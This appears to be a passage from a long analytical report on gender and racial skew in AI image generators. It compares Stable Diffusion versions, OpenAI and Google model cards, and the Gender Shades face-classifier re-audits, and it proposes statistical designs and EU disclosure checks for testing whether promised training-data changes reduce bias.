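For "a beautiful painting of woman", a prompt without an occupation, the retrained model drew more Asian women but not more Black or Indian women. When the researchers also trained the model on prompts about sports, personal descriptions and 150 captions with a particular style or setting, racial bias on new captions of that last kind fell from 0.37 to 0.19, but the model also seemed to draw more people with a blend of male and female features.

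The lead author looked through pictures generated from 19 prompts written by users and found a few side effects. Some faces had an unnatural texture, some cartoons looked noisier, and one prompt for the rapper Snoop Dogg produced a weaker likeness.

Changing the denoising network sometimes taught the model to alter a face just enough to change the classifier's answer, which improved the bias score even though a person looking at the picture still saw the original sex. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend changing the text encoder or adding a few trained tokens to the start of the prompt. Five such tokens cut bias by sex to 0.24, almost as low as retraining the text encoder did. The original model must therefore already have been able to draw women in many of these jobs, but rarely did so by default.

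*On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025) applies a related approach to newer systems that use one language model to both interpret and generate pictures. It trains the model further on examples and penalises it for favouring one group, and reports less bias by sex and race with little loss of quality.

### Less skew without new data

Each of Shen and colleagues' main training runs took about 48 hours on eight high-end processors. This is far less computation than training a generator from scratch, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) describes a method that avoids retraining. While Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates an image, the software estimates the finished picture and uses CLIP to compare it with descriptions such as "a male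 person" and "a female person". It then adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt to move the picture towards the chosen group.

This cut the score for gender imbalance across six professions from 0.85 to 0.26 without changing the training data or the model's weights.

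## Whether later model versions became less skewed

These experiments show that a developer can change who a model draws by changing its training data, but not that any company has done so in a product. To find out whether skew fell from one version to the next, someone has to give both versions the same prompts, label the people in the same way and publish both results. In the comparisons that exist, skew fell in some models and not in others. The model cards that OpenAI and Google have published for their image models since May 2025 contain no such comparison, so those models could be better or worse than the ones they replaced.

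### Where skew fell

The clearest reductions in skew come from developers' own tests. OpenAI reported that in pictures of individuals, the share of men fell from 86% with DALL·E 3 to 79% with GPT-4o, and the share of white people fell from 90% to 67%. Google reported that the share of women in pictures across 140 professions rose from 30% with Imagen 2 to 36% with Imagen 3.

OpenAI's plan to add more diverse training examples can't explain its result, because the company announced the plan in the same document that reported the result. Google worked on its training data for Imagen 3 but changed the model at the same time, so any difference from earlier versions can't be attributed to the data alone.

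### Stability AI after 2023

In June 2023, Stability AI described plans to train models on data from particular countries and cultures. That November it released Japanese Stable Diffusion XL, which accepts prompts in Japanese and is designed to reflect Japanese culture in its pictures. This partly fulfilled those plans. But a separate model for one country doesn't help people who use the general one, and a model that draws convincing Japanese offices can still show mostly men working in them.

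When the company launched Stable Diffusion 3.5 in October 2024, it made the broader claim that the model would show people with different skin tones and features without lengthy prompts. The University of Virginia audit described earlier gives this some support, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo had the widest variety of skin tones of the three models tested. Its ethnic mix, however, was the furthest from the US census. The audit included no earlier version of Stable Diffusion, so it can't show whether 3.5 was an improvement. Stability AI has also disclosed too little about the training data for anyone to attribute the variety to a change in that data.

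### Four versions, one set of prompts

The best evidence on Stable Diffusion covers older versions. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, published in September 2026, Shesh Narayan Gupta and Nik Bear Brown of Northeastern University tested four of them on 20 occupations. Ten were traditionally male, such as pilot and programmer, and ten were traditionally female, such as nurse and librarian. The researchers generated 20 images for each of five prompt wordings per occupation, or 2,000 images per version and 8,000 in all.

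Their stereotype score is the distance in percentage points between a job's share of men and 50%, averaged over the 20 jobs. A score of 0 means every job has an even split, and 50 means every job shows only one sex. They also compared the share of women in each job with US workforce figures for 2023.

| | Men | Mean stereotype score | Women, compared with the workforce | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
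| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | 27.1 points too few | 56.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | 27.6 points too few | 57.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 32.5 | 31.2 points too few | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | 20.4 points too few | 62.0% |

The first two versions produced nearly the same share of men. Stable Diffusion XL produced the highest share, although Stability AI had told The Washington Post that it invested significantly in reducing bias in that model. Women made up 31% of the hair stylists it generated, compared with 92% of hair stylists in the United States.

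Runway also compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL before any retraining. The share of women in the images was almost the same, at 31% and 32%, while the share of people with light skin rose from 81% to 91%. The two teams used different prompts, but neither found a clear increase in the share of women from Stable Diffusion XL's predecessor to XL, and both found a shift towards whiter or lighter-skinned people.

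Gupta and Brown call this pattern a "deployment gap", in which a widely used version is more biased than the versions before and after it. The gap matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because OpenAI can move all ChatGPT users to a new model overnight, but people who have built Stable Diffusion XL into their own software keep its skew until they choose to switch.

### Fewer men, but no better score

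Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated about seven percentage points fewer men than version 1.5, but its stereotype score was 0.2 points higher. Chance alone could move either model's stereotype score by about a point, so this difference is too small to separate them. It still seems odd that a model that generates fewer men is no closer to balance.

Two invented models show how this can happen. If the first draws men in 80% of pilot images and 50% of babysitter images, its overall share of men is 65% and its score is 15. If the second draws men in 98% of pilot images and 20% of babysitter images, its overall share of men falls to 59%, but its score rises to 39. The share of men falls because the second model draws mostly women as babysitters.

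Something milder happened in Stable Diffusion. Splitting the published averages by type of job gives these approximate shares:

| Share of men | Traditionally male jobs | Traditionally female jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 94% | 60% | 34 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 96% | 59% | 37 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 97% | 66% | 31 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 95% | 45% | 50 points |
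| US workforce | 80% | 19% | 61 points |

All of the improvement was in traditionally female jobs. In traditionally male jobs, women remained around 5% of the people shown, and the share of pilots shown as men rose from 80–88% in the earlier versions to 98% in the last.

Even among the traditionally female jobs, some changes reduced the skew and others increased it. Teachers and social workers, who had been at least 71% men in every earlier version, fell to 45% men, much closer to an even split. Receptionists, babysitters, librarians and preschool teachers moved further from an even split. The published figures imply that, as a group, they went from roughly 45% men or more in version 1.5 to 31% or less in version 3 Medium. The average distance from an even split across all ten jobs therefore barely changed, from about 14 points to 13.

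Later versions of Stable Diffusion came no closer than older ones to showing equal shares of men and women. They did come closer to the US workforce, because most receptionists and preschool teachers are women and the older versions drew far too many men in those jobs.

Representation bias fell, as the newest version shows women more often than the older ones, which drew men for almost everything. But association bias rose, because the newest version ties sex more closely to occupation. A user who asks it for a pilot and a librarian is more likely to get a male pilot and a female librarian. A developer who reported only the overall share of men would show real progress but miss this change.

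"Stereotype score" is also a misleading name, because the score measures gender imbalance in either direction. A model that draws 80% of nurses as men scores 30, and so does one that draws 20% as men, although only the second follows the stereotype.

### How much of the change is real

The result depends heavily on which jobs are included. Without teachers and social workers, the share of men would have fallen by about four points between version 1.5 and version 3 Medium, instead of seven.

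Gupta and Brown publish a full set of figures for five jobs: programmer, construction worker, firefighter, cleaner and nurse. For these jobs, the last of the four versions drew the most men, 87% on average, compared with 84% for version 1.5. An auditor who tested only these jobs would have concluded that the model got worse.

Image size is the most serious problem with the set-up. Gupta and Brown generated every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, which suits the first two versions, but Stability AI built Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium for 1,024 by 1,024. At the smaller size, Stable Diffusion XL often produces cropped or distorted pictures, so its figure of 81% men may be higher or lower than what users normally get. Gupta and Brown describe their settings as the defaults and discuss size only when comparing Stable Diffusion with an OpenAI model. The test needs to be repeated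 at the right size because the peak at Stable Diffusion XL is the main support for their "deployment gap".

They also gave every version the same guidance weight, 7.5. Guidance can change the balance of men and women in the images, and the same weight doesn't have the same effect in every model.

DeepFace, the labelling software, could have created some of the trend. As an earlier section described, it recognised women much more reliably in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 than in those from version 2.1. If DeepFace correctly labelled 71% of the women drawn by version 2.1 and 93% of those drawn by version 3 Medium, and made no mistakes with men, both models would really have drawn about 32% women, and the apparent improvement would come entirely from the software.

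The earlier check by hand, which turned up two disagreements in 50 images, can't rule this out because it covered only about 12 images per version, perhaps four of which showed women. If DeepFace had missed 29% of the women in each of the first three versions, the reviewer would have expected to find about four mistakes in the whole sample, so finding two would not be surprising. Such errors could explain the smaller change in the overall average, but the changes for teachers and social workers are too large.

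Gupta and Brown also set DeepFace to return a label even when it can't find a face. They report that every image contained a detectable face, which would make the setting harmless. That would be surprising for thousands of workplace scenes, half of them generated at the wrong size.

The reported margin of error for each version, 1.8 points either way, is probably too narrow. The images for every job came from the same 20 random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting noise. The noise affects whether a picture shows a man or a woman, so a seed that tends to produce men for one job may do the same for others. If so, the 2,000 images contain less information than 2,000 independent ones would.

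A few of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the overall share of men as 76.4%, with a range of 75.1% to 78.7%, which isn't centred on that figure. It reports 68.5% men from 100 images for GPT Image 1, but 100 images can't produce half a percentage point, and the results for separate jobs average 70%. It also lists six jobs as mostly male in all four versions, although its figures show women in the majority among version 3 Medium's teachers and social workers. These errors don't change the order of the models, but they suggest that the paper needed more checking.

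The rise in the share of white people from 56.7% to 62.0% is harder to judge. With 2,000 images per version, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but DeepFace makes more mistakes with race than with sex, and Gupta and Brown leave a full analysis of race for later work. Runway measured lighter skin in Stable Diffusion XL, which makes a real shift more plausible. Neither study suggests that newer versions had become more ethnically diverse.

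Gupta and Brown published their settings, scripts and summary results, but not the images. Because the models are open-weight, other researchers can generate the pictures again at a larger size and check more of the labels. But repeating the test would not isolate the effect of the new training data, because Stability AI also changed the design of the models.

### OpenAI's promise for "the coming months"

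OpenAI's promise about data is easier to check than Stability AI's because it came with measurements. OpenAI said in the GPT-4o card of March 2025 that it planned to improve the model's outputs "in the coming months", partly by "incorporating more diverse examples into the post-training mixture". It also gave a baseline and named the two metrics it would use to track progress, entropy and heterogeneous output frequency. It set no target, but anyone could have judged the next model by whether those numbers rose.

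OpenAI told the BBC much the same thing in October 2025, so the statement was not a new commitment prompted by the BBC's reporting. After seven months, the company still described the work as under way.

OpenAI released its next flagship image model, which it later called ChatGPT Images 1.5, on December 16, 2025. According to *OpenAI releases new image model* (Goldman, 2025), the company promoted it as better at precise editing and up to four times faster, amid worries that OpenAI was falling behind its rivals. The model seems never to have had its own system card. In the system card for Images 2.0, OpenAI links to a system card for GPT-4o but to a launch announcement for Images 1.5.

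The Images 2.0 card appeared in April 2026, thirteen months after the promise. It doesn't give either metric, or any other figure for the sex, race or skin tone of the people shown, but it does report a large test of harmful content. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules and had an automated grader judge each image ten times. The grader found violations in 22% of the images, and OpenAI's filters caught 96.1% of those violations. A company that can grade images on this scale could also count how many of the doctors its model draws are women, so cost is unlikely to explain the missing figures.

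In September 2026, OpenAI came even closer to a comparison that would have tested its promise. The card for Images 2.5 compares two new models with Images 2.0 on the same prompts across nine categories of harmful content, but the categories do not include sex or ethnicity. The card also marks which differences are statistically significant. For example, the share of prompts that led to an unsafe image getting past the filters fell from 1.64% for Images 2.0 to 1.09% and 1.41% for the new models, and OpenAI notes that neither difference is significant.

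The same card describes the models as "trained on diverse datasets", and the rest of the sentence only lists data sources. OpenAI uses the same sentence in its system card for GPT-5.6, a family of language models. The wording is standard and has no bearing on who appears in the training pictures, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI kept its word.

OpenAI launched Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, promoting faster generation, animated pictures and more precise editing. The one-line description of the new system card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page mentions capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance (ways to show that a picture came from AI). It doesn't mention bias, though the safety evaluations could cover it.

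The cards from April and September are consistent with OpenAI having added the examples and reduced skew, added them with little effect, or dropped the plan. Outside tests don't settle which of these happened. In the audit by Balestri described earlier, about 97% of the people drawn by GPT Image 1.5 were white, compared with 67% for GPT-4o in OpenAI's own test. The two tests used different prompts and labelling software, so the gap could reflect the model, the method or both. The comparison gives no evidence that the new examples had reduced skew by December 2025.

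Developers may have stopped publishing these results for political reasons. Any published figure could be criticized by people who want more diversity or by those who see attempts to increase it as manipulation. The US order on "woke AI" came four months after the GPT-4o card, which fits OpenAI's record but not Google's, because Google had already stopped publishing such results in May 2025, before the order.

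### Google's tests without results

Google published detailed figures for Imagen 3 in 2024, but its *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) is much shorter. The card reports that specialised teams outside the development group tested the model for content safety and "representation". It gives no results from the representation tests, so readers can't tell whether Imagen 4 kept Imagen 3's progress.

The card makes one comparison with Imagen 3, reporting that Imagen 4 performed "similar to or better than" it in safety tests during development. Those tests covered violence, hate and sexualised content, but not demographic skew.

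Google's information about its training data also became less useful for judging skew. For Imagen 3, Google said it reviewed how the data represented people and wrote synthetic captions to vary the concepts in the data. For Imagen 4, it lists "data analysis" without saying what it analysed, and says the synthetic captions help teach the model small details. It also removed AI-generated pictures from the training data, partly so that the model wouldn't learn their biases. That could keep the model from copying the skew of earlier models, but it doesn't address skew in ordinary photographs.

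Google later moved image generation into its Gemini models, whose cards contain even less information about who appears in the pictures. Google DeepMind compares Gemini 3 Pro Image with rival models on 16 tests of quality and editing, based on which pictures people preferred. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) report similar comparisons. All three cards refer readers to the underlying language model's card for information about training data.

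| Card | Date | What the published results cover | Results on sex, ethnicity or skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | May 2025 | Human preference and speed | None, though a team tested "representation" |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 2025 | 16 tests of quality and editing | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | February 2026 | 9 tests of quality, editing and factual graphics | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | April 2026 | Harmful content and biological risk | None |
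| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | June 2026 | 13 tests of quality and editing | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | September 2026 | Harmful content, biological and cyber risk | None |

The two Gemini 3.1 cards mention a measurement of diversity, but it concerns the style of "non-natural images", such as drawings. All three Gemini cards list known limitations, including blurry small text and confusion between left and right, but none lists a tendency to show some groups more than others. All three also recommend the models for "historically accurate scenes", the kind of picture that Gemini got wrong in February 2024, but report no test of whether the people in such scenes are depicted accurately.

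Google tests each new Gemini image model against its predecessors on popular uses to make sure nothing has become noticeably worse. It could add prompts such as "a doctor" to these tests and publish the share of women in the images from both versions.

The two outside audits from 2026 described earlier found strong skew in models released after Imagen 3. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew almost only women for neutral prompts, the opposite of the skew Google measured in Imagen 3, and Imagen 4 Fast drew very few Black people. But neither audit included Imagen 3, so they can't show whether Google's models had become more or less skewed since 2024.

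## How to test a promised dataset change

Image generators still lack the kind of re-test that researchers have run on commercial face-analysis software, which guesses a person's sex or age from a photograph. The researchers measured the products, named the companies in the published results, and later ran the same test again.

### The same faces, 15 months apart

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii, in spring 2017. The researchers collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. Annotators labelled each person's sex from their name, title and appearance, and a dermatologist decided the skin type. The researchers then counted how often each product got the sex wrong.

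Most of the problem was not visible in the overall error rates. Microsoft's product misclassified 6.3% of all faces, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. The MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* reports that two of the three products were wrong more than 46% of the time for women with the darkest skin type. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time.

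Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then. The researchers also tested two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named, Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos.

| Error rate | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
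| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

Microsoft's mistakes on the set's roughly 270 women with darker skin fell from about 56 to about four, a drop too large to be due to chance.

It's harder to say how much of the improvement came from naming the companies. Amazon and Kairos did about as badly in 2018 as the named companies had in 2017, which suggests that the publicity mattered. But nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson, told MIT in February 2018 that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months. If so, IBM started well before the researchers sent it their results in December 2017.

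### What the companies said they changed

Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded and revised its training and benchmark data, begun collecting new data focused on skin tone, sex and age, and improved the classifier. Puri said IBM's new model used half a million images "with balanced types" and a different neural network.

Both companies therefore changed the data and the model together, as image developers did in the version changes described earlier. More balanced data probably helped, since results improved most for the group that face datasets tended to leave out. But the re-test can't separate the effect of the new data from the effect of the new classifiers, and neither company published a version with only one of the two changes.

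IBM also ran its own test on a copy of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer. A company that chooses the scoring rule after the auditor has published can report a much better result without changing its product.

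### New faces and new tasks

A better score on a well-known benchmark may overstate the improvement. The auditors had not given the companies the benchmark photographs before the 2018 re-test, but *Gender Shades* explains how to rebuild the set from parliamentary websites, and IBM did so.

Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, tested Microsoft's and Amazon's products on the same benchmark of parliamentarians and on a much larger collection of police-style portraits. They warn that companies may by then have used the benchmark in training. Amazon's error rate had dropped to 3.3% for darker-skinned women in the benchmark, but was 7.1% for African-American women in the portraits. Microsoft's rates were 4.1% in the benchmark and 3.7% in the portraits. Amazon's higher error rate on the portraits would be expected if its product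 had been tuned to the benchmark, although the two collections differ in other ways. Even 7.1% is far below the 31.4% from 2018, so much of Amazon's improvement was probably real.

The improvement was much less consistent across tasks. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company earlier audits had left out, on new pictures of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). The table shows the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-scoring of four groups, defined by sex and lighter or darker skin.

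| Gap between best and worst group | Guessing sex | Guessing age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.50 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed the gap on the task that auditors had publicized but had a very large gap on a task that auditors hadn't publicized. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only what the audits measure. Clarifai's smaller gap for age is not much of a success, because its guesses were right only 55% of the time overall.

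Face++ shows a similar weakness, which a test limited to the parliamentarians would have missed. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) tested it on ordinary, blurred, masked and otherwise altered photographs of cricketers from eight countries. Its accuracy for men and women differed by up to 38.5 points for players from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies, but by at most 10 points for players from Australia, England, New Zealand and South Africa.

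### A picture of a doctor has no correct answer

When software classifies the gender of members of parliament from photographs, each photograph has a fixed label, so labeling a woman as a man is a mistake, and everyone agrees that the ideal error rate is zero. A single generated picture of a male doctor isn't a mistake, because only a set of many pictures can be skewed, and only relative to a reference distribution that someone has chosen.

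A face classifier can improve for every group at once, as the 2018 versions mostly did. In an image generator's output, each group's share of the images counts toward a total of 100%, so one group can appear more often only if another appears less often. A developer can also overshoot by raising the share of women among generated doctors past the target, whereas a classifier's error rate can't fall below zero.

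The commercial incentives differ too. The three named companies cut their overall error by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so their products became more accurate as well as fairer. A generator that draws more female doctors isn't more accurate in that sense, and some customers will prefer the old mix of men and women.

Microsoft's own researchers drew much the same distinction. Ece Kamar called the classifier's problem mainly technical, and said it was harder to know when to step in if a system reflects society's biases. The company gave the example of a web search for "CEO" that returned mostly pictures of men at a time when women ran less than 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Asking an image model for a picture of "a CEO" is much more like that search than like guessing a parliamentarian's sex.

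The repeated audit is still a good template for testing a generator, but the test needs an agreed target and safeguards against companies improving only what they know auditors will check.

### Set the target before generating anything

A company that promises less bias could write, "By June 1, women will make up 40% to 60% of the people shown for each of these 50 jobs, compared with an average of 21% today." This invented promise includes a group, a set of roles, a baseline, a target and a date. The target implies a reference distribution of equal shares, which critics can dispute before the results come in. If the company chose the reference after seeing the results, it could pick whichever one made the new version look best.

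The same document should include the scoring rules, stating which software or people will label the pictures and how the company will handle unclear faces, refused prompts and low-confidence labels. IBM's 3.46% figure shows how much one of these choices can affect the result.

### Train two models that differ only in their data

To learn whether new data reduced the skew, a developer needs to compare a model trained on the old data with one trained on the new data. Both need the same design, text encoder and amount of training, as in Google DeepMind's CLIP experiments. For a large image generator, that could mean paying for a second full training run.

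Testing a change to post-training takes much less compute. The developer makes two copies of one finished base model and trains both for the same number of steps, one on the new, more diverse examples and the other on an equal number of ordinary examples with captions in the same style. Both copies need training because any further training can change who appears in the pictures. A developer who compared the diversified copy with the untouched base model would credit the new data with the effect of the extra training.

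Two models trained on identical data differ a little by chance, so the developer should repeat each training run with different random starting values. If women appear in 30%, 31% and 33% of the images from three models trained on the diversified data, and in 20%, 22% and 23% of the images from three trained on the ordinary data, the data are the likely cause of the difference. If the two sets of results overlap, the developer needs more runs to tell whether the data had an effect.

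Researchers can test a smaller model in place of the full product, as they did with GLIDE for DALL·E 2, but the full product may respond differently. Training on Runway's pictures had a much larger effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5 than on its successor.

A school or newspaper choosing an image generator may only need to know whether skew fell, not why, and it can learn that by comparing the old and new products as they are. But a company that credits its new data with the improvement needs the controlled pair to support that claim.

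### Control the prompts and keep some of them secret

The tester should switch off prompt rewriting for the main comparison, or save the rewritten text and send the same text to both models. A second comparison with rewriting on would show what users get. The difference between the two results indicates how much of the variety depends on the rewriter.

The tester should run both models with the same number of steps and at the picture size their developer intended. Each prompt should have its own starting noise, which both models use. Because guidance affects models differently, the tester should try several guidance weights and publish all the results.

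Some prompts should stay secret until the test is over. An outside group could write them and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list in advance, which would prove later that nobody had changed it. The secret prompts should differ from the public ones in several ways:

- new wordings for jobs on the public list
- jobs that are not on the list
- two people with different jobs in one picture
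- traits the company made no promise about, such as age or disability

Suppose the share of women rises from 21% to 45% for jobs on the public list, to 44% for new wordings of those jobs, and only from 22% to 27% for jobs not on the list. The improvement doesn't depend on exact wording, but it is only about a fifth as large for unlisted jobs. Testing the public list alone would have made the improvement look general.

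Each secret list of prompts works only once, because after the tester publishes it, the next version of the model may improve more on those prompts than on others, as may have happened with the parliamentarians.

The results should give each group's share for each job, and for combinations such as darker-skinned women, instead of only the overall totals.

### How many pictures are enough

Suppose the tester wants to detect a drop in the share of men from 86% to 79%, the change OpenAI reported between DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a change when there is none, and an 80% chance (called power) of finding the change if it is real. The number of independent images needed per version is then:

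n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of men. For shares of 0.86 and 0.79, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.1659) / 0.0049, or about 460 images per version.

Labelling errors increase the number of images needed. If software mislabelled about a quarter of the women as men but labelled all the men correctly, the seven-point change would appear to be about five points, and the tester would need about 630 images.

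A more serious problem is that images from one prompt are alike, so each extra one adds little information. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the number of images by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of images per prompt. The value of ρ is 0 if images from the same prompt are no more likely to show the same sex than images from different prompts, and 1 if they always do. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o, in which most prompts for individuals strongly favoured one sex, imply a ρ of about 0.6.

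| Images per prompt | Design effect | Images needed per version | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 460 | 460 |
| 5 | 3.4 | About 1,560 | About 310 |
| 20 | 12.4 | About 5,700 | About 285 |
| 100 | 60.4 | About 27,800 | About 280 |

Increasing the number of images per prompt from 20 to 100 adds about 22,000 images but reduces the number of prompts needed by fewer than ten. Writing more prompts is therefore a better way to measure the model's overall balance than generating more images from each.

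The table assumes that each version gets its own random selection of prompts. It is better to test both versions on the same prompts, because much of the variation between prompts then cancels out. In the best case, where the change is the same on every prompt, fewer than 200 images per version would be enough. Real changes are uneven, as they were across the versions of Stable Diffusion, so the number needed will usually be between the best case and the table's figure. A small pilot test can narrow it down.

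Testing each job separately takes many pictures. To detect a seven-point change for doctors, the tester needs 460 pictures of doctors per version. Doing the same for 20 jobs takes 9,200 pictures per version. If nothing had changed, 20 separate tests at the 5% level would still produce one false alarm on average. A stricter threshold to guard against this raises the requirement to about 870 pictures per job for each version.

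Larger changes are much easier to detect. Detecting a drop from 90% men to 70% takes only about 60 images per version. But changes in a small group's share are harder to detect. For one prompt, detecting a rise in the share of East Asian people from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 images per version, even though the share doubles. A company that tests just enough images to measure the balance between men and women could easily miss a real gain or loss for a small ethnic group.

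### What "diverse data" has to mean

Testing the model's outputs shows whether the pictures changed, but to check whether the company changed its training data as promised, a tester must know what the company meant by "diverse".

Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, examined how 135 image and text datasets used the word "diversity". They found at least five meanings, according to *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026), including variety in the content, in the people shown and in the annotators' backgrounds. A company could therefore truthfully call its dataset more diverse after hiring annotators from ten more countries, even if it hadn't changed any of the pictures.

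Zhao and colleagues want dataset makers to define diversity, choose a way to measure it and then check that the dataset has it. The table applies this to OpenAI's plan to add "more diverse examples" in post-training, using invented entries in the right-hand column.

| Step | What OpenAI's wording leaves open | A version that others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Diverse in sex, ethnicity, age, country or artistic style | The apparent sex and skin tone of people shown at work |
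| Measure | What to count | The share of women in pictures whose captions name one of 50 jobs but no sex |
| Evaluate | How anyone would know | An outside team labels random samples from the old and new sets and publishes both results |

The measurement should also reflect how often each picture is used in training, so a company needs to report more than the number of pictures it added. Ten thousand new pictures make little difference if each is used once among a billion others, but they could matter a lot if training repeats them many times.

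General measures of variety are unsuitable for testing a promised dataset change. Some score a whole dataset by how much its items differ, so a company could raise the score by adding more landscapes or camera angles.

In 2018, IBM announced a set of 36,000 faces spread equally across ethnicities, sexes and ages, according to Axios' *IBM releases image data to improve facial recognition AI* (2018). Anyone with the pictures could check this claim by counting the faces in each group, although they would need IBM's list of ethnic groups to check the split by ethnicity. IBM used location tags to get a mix of countries in a separate set of a million images, but that doesn't guarantee a mix of skin tones or sexes.

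An auditor can check a developer's claim about a dataset even if the dataset isn't published. By labelling 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, the auditor can estimate the share of women to within about three percentage points, however large the dataset is. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) describes a statistical method for this kind of audit. The method tests whether a face dataset contains equal numbers of men and women, compares its ages and skin types with those of a real population, and allows for the labelling software's mistakes.

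Collecting more diverse data can also harm the people it is meant to represent. Raji and colleagues give the example of IBM's Diversity in Faces, a collection of Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be in a facial recognition dataset. Companies often collect extra pictures of the groups their data lacks, so those groups lose more privacy. A developer that promises more diverse data should therefore state where the new pictures come from as well as who is in them.

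### What the EU requires companies to publish

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content. This applies to image generators that count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form providers must fill in. One stated aim is to help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its training data are.

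The form has two places to describe who is in the data. In one, providers describe relevant characteristics of the whole dataset, such as "demographic specificities", but only if the information is readily available and giving it is relevant and practicable. A provider that has never labelled the people in its pictures could reasonably leave this blank. In the other, providers describe the content they scraped from the web, including its geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics. Providers don't have to give numbers in either place, and the European Commission states that they don't have to disclose the exact mix of their data.

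A summary could comply with the rules without revealing whether women appear in 10% or 50% of the pictures of doctors. Providers report the amount of image data by ticking one of three boxes: under a million images, a million to a billion, or more than a billion. Adding 50,000 pictures of female surgeons to a large dataset would almost never change which box applies.

The information also depends on where the pictures come from:

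| Source of the new pictures | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Scraped from the web | A description, and a list of the top 10% of web domains by amount of content |
| Large public datasets | Names and links |
| Licensed from rights holders, such as a stock-photo agency | That it has such licences, and for which kinds of content |
| Made with another AI model | That it used such data, and which model made them if that model is on the market |

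If OpenAI bought its diverse examples from a stock-photo agency, the public might learn only that it had licensed some images.

The list of domains is more useful. An outsider could visit the sites and count the people in a sample of pictures to estimate what the company collected. The estimate would be rough, because the list doesn't show which pictures remained after filtering or how often the model trained on them. Small companies may list fewer domains.

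The summaries must cover post-training as well as the main training run. When a provider trains an existing model further on data that require a new summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A reader comparing two editions could see that a company had added a new source, but couldn't confirm that the new pictures were more diverse unless the company published more than the minimum.

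The duty to publish began on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027. The Commission's AI Office can enforce only what the form requires. It can demand corrections, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Which steps need the company

| Step | Open-weight model | Hosted product |
|---|---|---|
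| Choose a target | Outsiders can choose one, but only the company can commit to it | Same |
| Train two models that differ only in data | Outsiders, with data of their own | Company |
| Switch off prompt rewriting | Outsiders | Company |
| Fix the noise, steps and guidance | Outsiders | Mostly the company |
| Write secret prompts | Outsiders | Outsiders |
| Label the images and report each group and job | Outsiders | Outsiders |
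| Count who appears in the training data | Company, unless the data are public | Company |

If a model's weights are open, outsiders can do almost every part of the test except examine the developer's own data. They can train two copies of the model on pictures they choose, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion, to see whether changing the data can reduce bias in that model. This doesn't show whether the developer made such a change, or whether the change caused an improvement in the next release.

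A company could let an outside auditor test a hosted product without handing over its model or data. The auditor would send the secret prompts and the starting noise for each image. The company would run both versions and return every picture, and the auditor would label the pictures without knowing which version made each one. To check that the company hadn't picked the best results, the auditor could watch it regenerate a random sample and see whether the pictures matched.

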